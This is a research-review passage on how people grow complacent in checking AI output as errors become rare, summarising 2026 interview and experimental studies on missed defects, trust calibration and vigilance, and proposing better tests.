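As models improve, users will see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One checked a system's work at first, then decided it was good enough and stopped checking. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it". The interviews couldn't show how long the renewed care lasted.

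The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. People readily identified faulty code when a visible check failed, but when defective code passed the checks, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human monitoring, which has found that people detect a signal less often when it is rarer and when they have to watch for longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that very accurate output can be harder to check because people are more likely to miss the few errors that remain. *Flow-by-Flow* presents no new data from people.

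People can miss a larger share of a tool's errors and still be left with fewer if the tool makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 edits, 200 of them wrong, and the user catches 60% of the errors, leaving 80. If a better tool gets only 20 wrong, the user could miss all of them and still end up with fewer errors. The improvement can disappear if people use the tool much more. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%. The remaining errors may also be more serious, especially if people start using the tool for more important work.

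When errors are rare, trust calibration is also a poor guide to whether people catch mistakes. Someone who believes every edit is right, when 98% are, is only two percentage points off but will accept every wrong edit.

The 2026 experiments that vary how often an AI is wrong don't establish how well people catch rare errors. Anthis and colleagues' diagram experiment tested no error rate below 10%, and participants saw whether each diagram was right, so they didn't have to detect errors themselves. Jones and colleagues' first experiment comes closer to testing this. All the students learned the correct answers as they went along. When the assistant's final answer was wrong, 23 of 24 students adopted it if its first four answers had all been right, compared with 15 of 21 if only two of the four had been. This suggests that people accept an error more readily after a run of correct answers,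 but the groups were small, the students were unsure of their own answers, and the run was only four answers long. A better test would plant the same error after 10, 50 or 200 correct edits and record how many people flag it.

Until someone runs such a test, it is unclear what would keep people alert. A permanent notice that AI makes mistakes probably won't, because it looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Kelley and colleagues' respondents disliked such reminders but welcomed advice to double-check results, and some wanted to know how. One said that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI" and asked for ways to do it quickly.
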